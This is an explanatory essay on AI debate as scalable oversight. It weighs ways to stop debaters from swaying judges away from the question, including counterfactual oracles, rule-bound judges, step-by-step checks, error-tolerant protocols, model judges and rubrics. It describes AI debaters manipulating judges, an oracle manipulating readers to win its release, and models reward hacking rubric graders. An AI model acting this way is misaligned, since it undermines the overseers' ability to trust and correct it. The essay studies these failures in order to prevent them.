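An intermediate format restricts only the judge's verdict. One AI answers the question in its own words, a second criticizes the answer, and the judge decides whether it correctly answers the question. Elasky and colleagues used this format in their experiments with a proposer and a critic, and Li and colleagues likewise describe debate as an argument about whether an AI's output is correct.

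This format needs far fewer verdicts than twenty questions because the proposer does the searching, so a single verdict can approve one answer out of a million. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones. If the proposer is right 70% of the time, about 98% of the answers the judge accepts will be right. If the proposer is right only 10% of the time, that falls to about 68%, so the format works best with a proposer that is already fairly good.

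The format also makes it harder to reward an off-question answer, because the judge would have to declare that a warning about a pump correctly answers a question about fonts. That might make some judges hesitate, but it wouldn't stop all of them, as the mock juries in the fuel filter case showed.

The proposer can still reply that antibiotics don't work against flu, as long as the instructions tell the judge to count a justified correction as an answer. It can also say "4" and then mention the pump, since the output is still correct. Nothing forces it to leave the answer out, but it has little reason to mention the pump, because a judge who follows the instructions gives no credit for the extra information.

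The critic's reward affects whether it will point out that an answer misses the question. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree with the proposer, and both could win. This spares the critic from having to attack a good solution, but it would be risky in training. If the proposer answers a question about fonts with a warning about the pump, and both expect the judge to accept it, a critic who can win by agreeing has no reason to object. In a zero-sum game, the critic wins only if the judge rejects the answer, so it will always raise the objection, but it will also object to answers that are right.

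In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where a critic helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. That is encouraging, but the tasks were programming problems and logic puzzles, where it is clear what counts as a correct solution.

Many questions have no single correct answer. "Alaska" and "Bali" are both acceptable answers to a question about where to go on vacation. A judge who only decides whether an answer is acceptable gives the proposer no reason to look for the best one. If the critic can win by naming a better destination, the judge is again comparing two outputs, although only the proposer's can reach the user.

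Research tasks are harder still because they come with unwritten requirements. Li and colleagues give the example of a data analysis that computes hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then reports the most surprising one. Nobody told the AI not to do that, but a good judge should reject the result. To do so, the judge has to consider what the person asking wanted, beyond the literal question. A debater can then argue that the person most wanted something else.

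## Would a different judge or different judging rules help?

The remaining proposals let debaters word their answers freely and change the judging instead. Collman lists several in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, but calls them lightly edited brainstorming and thinks most are unpromising. Others come from people who were worried about judges making mistakes rather than ignoring the question, and some of these are more useful here.

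### Hiding the answer

In AI safety, an oracle is a system restricted to answering questions. Armstrong (2016), in *Three Oracle designs*, drafted ways to get safe, useful information from one. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, then worked out the counterfactual oracle, the design that Collman borrows. They worried that an oracle would word its answers to manipulate readers into releasing it.

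In their design, a random event occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the truth to emerge and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do people read its answer. The reward is

I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when the oracle gives its honest expectation. The oracle earns nothing from answers that people read, so it gains nothing by influencing readers.

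Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only predictions that were kept hidden. Publishing a prediction changed the profit. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

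In Collman's version, developers use a human judge's verdict for training but discard the winning output. Users see only outputs from debates judged by a model that predicts human verdicts, so the human judge can no longer choose an output for them to see. Collman thinks this changes little, because the judge's main reason to reward an off-question answer is to influence later debates, and the verdict still does that.

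The original design works because the scoring is done by a program, which compares a forecast with a share price and gives the same score whatever happens next. Collman's version returns the scoring to a human. Using a program instead would limit debate to questions with measurable answers. If the question were whether a medical treatment works, for example, somebody would have to test the treatment whenever the answer was hidden. Training would also be slow, since hiding one answer in 100 means asking 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples.

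According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, counterfactual oracles are safer only to the degree that they become blind to the consequences of their predictions. In debate, the judge would have to be blind to consequences instead.

### A judge who never makes exceptions

Collman also imagines recruiting "Kant 2.0", a judge who follows the rules whatever the consequences. This proposal targets his first premise, that the judge picks the winner based on the expected results.

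Collman objects that a debater might talk this judge out of their principles, and that we might not want such a judge's values to shape the answers. For example, if someone asks for information that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, a judge who considers only accuracy will reward the most accurate answer. He suggests that a second judge, who cares about consequences, could screen the first judge's choice.

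The second judge could block an answer but couldn't award Bob the win for his plan to reduce existential risk. Debaters would therefore still have a reason to answer the question asked, as long as blocked answers don't affect training. But if they don't, nothing discourages debaters from producing dangerous answers. If developers penalize blocked answers, debaters have a reason to persuade the second judge too, perhaps by arguing that a trivial answer like "4" wastes an opportunity and should be blocked.

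The objection about values seems the weaker of the two, because people can keep to a rule in one role without being rigid about everything. A tax inspector can care about poverty and still refuse to count a gift to a food bank as tax paid. The more important question is how long a judge can keep to the rule against a very persuasive debater, and Collman expects nearly everyone to give in eventually.

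Most people aren't much like Kant 2.0. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 303 people situations in which a rule conflicted with a sensible outcome. In one, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and has said to spend no more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. 92.3% of participants said they would buy it. In another, 83.3% said they would drive through a red light to help someone who had fainted. The size of the exception mattered, as 59.6% approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside.

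The flour case is a poor match for Collman's argument because buying the flour gives the friend what they wanted. The red light case is closer, since the driver breaks a sensible rule for the sake of something else. Both cases were imagined, with no debater arguing either side, but they make it harder to assume that an ordinary judge will put the instructions first.

### An advocate for the rules, or a coin

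Another option is to add a third AI that argues for following the rules. Someone would have to train it, probably with human feedback, which brings back the problem of finding a human who judges by the rules.

Collman's main doubt is whether the advocate would add anything under optimal play. If a persuasive argument for the rules existed, an optimal debater would give a direct answer and use that argument to defend it. If optimal debaters don't do this, the argument must fail more often than it succeeds. Collman thinks an advocate might still persuade the judge perhaps 30% of the time in some cases, and calls this a "saving throw".

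Even that 30% depends on at least one debater answering the question. If both ignore it, the judge has no direct answer to choose, however persuasive the advocate is. The advocate would need permission to give an answer, or the judge to reject both outputs. An advocate is more useful while debaters still make mistakes. Scott Harris, who judged the 2013 college final, thought Northwestern had neglected a strong argument for sticking to the topic, which an advocate could have made.

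The judge could also favor the direct answer only with some probability p. As we saw, optimal debaters then answer the question only if p is above one half. The size of p also affects how strongly training favors answering. Whatever the opponent does, a debater who answers instead of ignoring the question changes their chance of winning by

p − 1/2

This is 50 percentage points if the judge always follows the rules, but only 20 if p is 70%. Occasional exceptions weaken the signal, but the judge still gets no off-question answers at equilibrium.

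It is also unclear who would toss the coin. If the judge tosses it and it lands on "direct answer" while the building is burning, the judge has as much reason as before to disobey. Software could enforce the result, but another judge would have to identify which output was the direct answer.

### What should the rule be?

Even a judge who follows instructions perfectly needs a rule that makes honest debaters win, and such a rule is hard to write. In 2020, Abram Demski argued that the obvious rule, voting for whichever answer seems more likely to be true, gives debaters a poor training signal. He used a thought experiment in which the judge can add two numbers but no more.

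Suppose the list is 5, 14, 9, 22, 11, 8, 13 and 9, which adds to 91. Alice says 92 and gives no details. Bob says 91, and adds that the first four numbers come to 50 and the last four to 41. The judge can confirm that 50 and 41 make 91, but can't check either of those two sums.

Bob gains little by breaking the sum into parts, even though this is how debate is supposed to make hard questions checkable. If the judge trusts neither debater, the breakdown just adds two more unverified claims. If the judge has learned to trust whoever answers first, they may believe Alice anyway. The training signal is also poor early on, when debaters don't yet reliably expose false breakdowns, so the judge has no reason to trust an unchallenged one.

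Demski considered two alternative rules. One treats every statement as established until someone refutes it, which rewards whoever has the last word. Under the other, the first debater caught in a falsehood loses, which rewards saying as little as possible, as Alice did.

Paul Christiano replied that the judge should consider how much of the debate is left. With no steps left, the judge makes their best guess. If there are N + 1 steps left and nobody challenges anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended every statement in a further debate of N steps. If somebody challenges a statement, the debate moves to that statement, and the judge decides on that alone.

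Under this rule, Alice can't ignore Bob's breakdown. She has to dispute one of the halves, so she says the first four numbers come to 51. Bob splits them into pairs that come to 19 and 31. Alice says the second pair comes to 32, the judge adds 9 and 22, and Alice loses.

Christiano acknowledged that the assumption is false at the start of training. Even at the end, when a claim goes unchallenged, this shows only that neither debater expects to gain much from challenging it. Demski still worried about circular arguments and chains of reasoning too long to follow within the debate. Christiano answered that when no steps are left, the judge should accept only self-evident claims. Any doubt about the last claims would then carry back up to the original answer.

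This rule deals with Demski's problem better than with Collman's, because it affects what the judge believes but not what the judge does with that belief. It may even make an off-question answer easier to support. If Bob says that a pump in the flood barrier is failing and Alice knows it is true, she has no reason to challenge him. The judge then accepts the warning, and Bob can use the space he would have needed for evidence to add another warning.

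### One step at a time

In the debate about the sum, the judge ended up considering only 9 + 22. Some formats narrow the judge's view further by showing each step without the rest of the transcript. Collman expects question-ignoring to be less of a problem in these formats, because a judge may see the conclusion that they should break the rules without seeing the argument for it.

For example, the judge might be told to assume that a bridge's opening-day program is dated 1932 and that the town printed such programs only on opening day. The judge then decides whether it follows that the bridge opened in 1932. If a third statement says that the judge should answer "no" because this will save lives, most judges would probably still answer "yes". Collman is wary of relying on judges to do this against a superintelligent debater, even if the judge is carefully chosen and the debater is limited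 to 1,000 characters. A message as short as "Your house is on fire", which has 21 characters, could be enough to distract a judge from the question.

Judges also lose context they may need. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments but disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

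The same paper, from September 2026, proposes a protocol in which a person accepts an AI's claim only after it passes enough checks. Suppose an AI says a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists all the requirements, such as that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. For each check, they pick one requirement at random, ask the AI for the relevant entries and compare these with the records. If any check fails, they reject the schedule. Each passed check multiplies a running score by 1/q, where q is an upper bound on the chance that a false claim passes. The organizer accepts the schedule once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they are willing to take of accepting a false claim.

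Say a correctly performed check has a 10% chance of exposing a false claim, and the organizer performs at least 99% of checks correctly. Then q is

1 − 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.901

and the organizer needs 29 passed checks to keep the risk to 5%. If the AI always supplies what they ask for, a true claim has at least a 75% chance of surviving all 29.

An AI can't raise this score by offering valuable information, and the claim stays the same throughout the review. The organizer could still knowingly record a pass for a failed check, but the guarantee assumes they are 99% reliable whatever the AI says. To get a false claim accepted this way, the AI would have to persuade the organizer at every check that should have failed, but it would have to persuade an ordinary judge only once.

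The protocol needs a claim that is definitely true or false, and checks with a known chance of exposing it if it is false. Few research questions come with such checks. So far, every test of the protocol has used a second model in place of the human. The protocol also starts from a claim that somebody has already chosen to review, so a person who wants their question answered still has to make sure that the claim answers it.

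### Allowing for some bad verdicts

A debate could be designed to tolerate a few human errors instead of preventing them all. Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to do this in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check themselves. Irving assumes that people answer at most a small fraction, ε, of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim, and Bob may overrule the human's answers on up to that fraction of questions. Under optimal play, Alice then wins only if her argument holds up no matter which answers Bob overrules.

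Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. Suppose also that Alice's claim needs support from a majority of 99 papers. If 66 support it, Bob can reduce that to 56, and she still wins. If only 50 support it, he can reduce that to 40, and she loses even though her claim is true.

Collman's exceptions would count as errors here, so this protocol could tolerate a judge who occasionally rewards something more important than the answer. But the judge's error rate depends on which questions we count. The judge might be wrong about only ten of 1,000 ordinary questions, but if the debaters steer every debate to one of those ten, the judge will be wrong every time. UK AISI recognizes this problem. It is especially serious for Collman's argument because his debaters win by looking for exceptions the judge will accept. *Automated Alignment is Harder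 Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents doing research: under optimization pressure, their mistakes are concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

It is also hard to know what ε should be. One commenter asked how to measure the error rate on questions with no known answers. A reply suggested giving some questions to larger, more expert teams with more time, or raising ε until the system stops making progress and then lowering it a little. The second method finds roughly the highest ε at which the system still makes progress, which may be less cautious than developers need.

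### Model judges

Collman thinks highly capable debaters would answer questions reliably only if every debate had a non-human judge. He doesn't know how to build such a judge, which would have to use debate to further human values within certain constraints and couldn't apply those values consistently to every decision.

Language models seem more likely than people to stick to a rule. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Precedent affected its decisions but sympathy for the defendant didn't, while professional judges showed the opposite pattern. Prompts designed to make the model behave more like a human judge didn't work. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. When told to decide by either law or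 justice, the models largely ignored the other.

The models that DiSorbo and colleagues tested also refused most exceptions. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to consider the flour purchase as a consequentialist, it still wouldn't spend the extra cent, reasoning that the friend might be upset. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

This literalness helps keep a debate on the question, but it has a drawback. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones* (2026), Posner noted that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. Collman's second objection to Kant 2.0 was much the same.

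Training on human decisions can make models less literal. DiSorbo and colleagues found that 50 examples with people's explanations were enough to make OpenAI models grant exceptions more as people do, even in unrelated situations. Katz and Zamir's models became somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what judges would decide. But if human judges sometimes reward off-question answers, a model that accurately predicts their verdicts will too. Developers could instead train the model on what people say they believe, but once people know that these reports train the judge, they have the same reason to misreport their beliefs.

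A rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, changes what the model is rewarded for. For the question about the hospital's leaflet, the criteria might be that the answer names a font (5 points), explains why patients can read it (3) and considers the printing cost (2). An answer that meets the first two earns 80% of the reward, and a warning about the backup generator adds nothing to the score, however valuable it is.

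But whoever writes the rubric has to know roughly what a good answer looks like. If the rubric for "Which antibiotic will cure my flu?" gives points for naming an antibiotic, it penalizes the correct reply, which is that none will.

Models also learn to exploit rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and checked the results with a panel of three stronger models. With a weak grader, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had leveled off. A better grader reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. Some of the mistaken credit went to text on the right topic that didn't make the required point.

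The rubrics also caused trouble. Even with the better grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this was because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. So a rubric can stop a debater from replacing the answer but still encourage padding. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers a partial remedy by scoring each training step on a random part of the rubric, so that the model can't rely on a template. In debate, developers would want to score every step on whether the output answers the question.

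Nobody in the legal experiments trained an opponent to beat the model judge. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Alice trained against a model judge and learned to fool it when Bob wasn't there to object. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that model judges can also favor an answer because of its position or length. A model with a rubric may therefore be less likely than a person to knowingly reward an off-question answer, but easier to convince that a wrong answer is right.

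### What each proposal fixes

The proposals that narrow the judge's task look more promising than those that rely on the judge's character, but they cover fewer questions.

| Proposal | If the judge could be misled | If the judge is tempted to reward something else | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard outputs that a human has judged | No help | Removes only the wish to show users the winning output | The verdict still trains the debaters |
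| Judge who always follows the rules | No help | Works until a debater persuades them otherwise | May reward dangerous answers |
| Advocate for the rules | Little help | Helps if a debater misses a good argument | There may be no direct answer to choose |
| Judge who follows the rules with probability p | No help | Works if p is above one half | Weaker training signal |
| Christiano's rule | Rewards answers that debaters can defend | No help | The judge may still act on something else |
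| One step at a time | Mixed, because judges lose context | Hides the argument for breaking the rules | Short appeals may still work |
| Acceptance only after passed checks | Limits the risk of accepting a false claim | Gives no credit for other information | Needs a definite claim and suitable checks |
| Allowance for a fraction of errors | Helps if errors are rare | Helps if exceptions are rare | Debaters can seek out the bad cases |
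| Model that predicts human verdicts | Copies human mistakes and adds its own | Copies human exceptions | The original problem |
| Model with a fixed rubric | Debaters can exploit it | Gives off-question answers little or no credit | The rubric may penalize the right answer |
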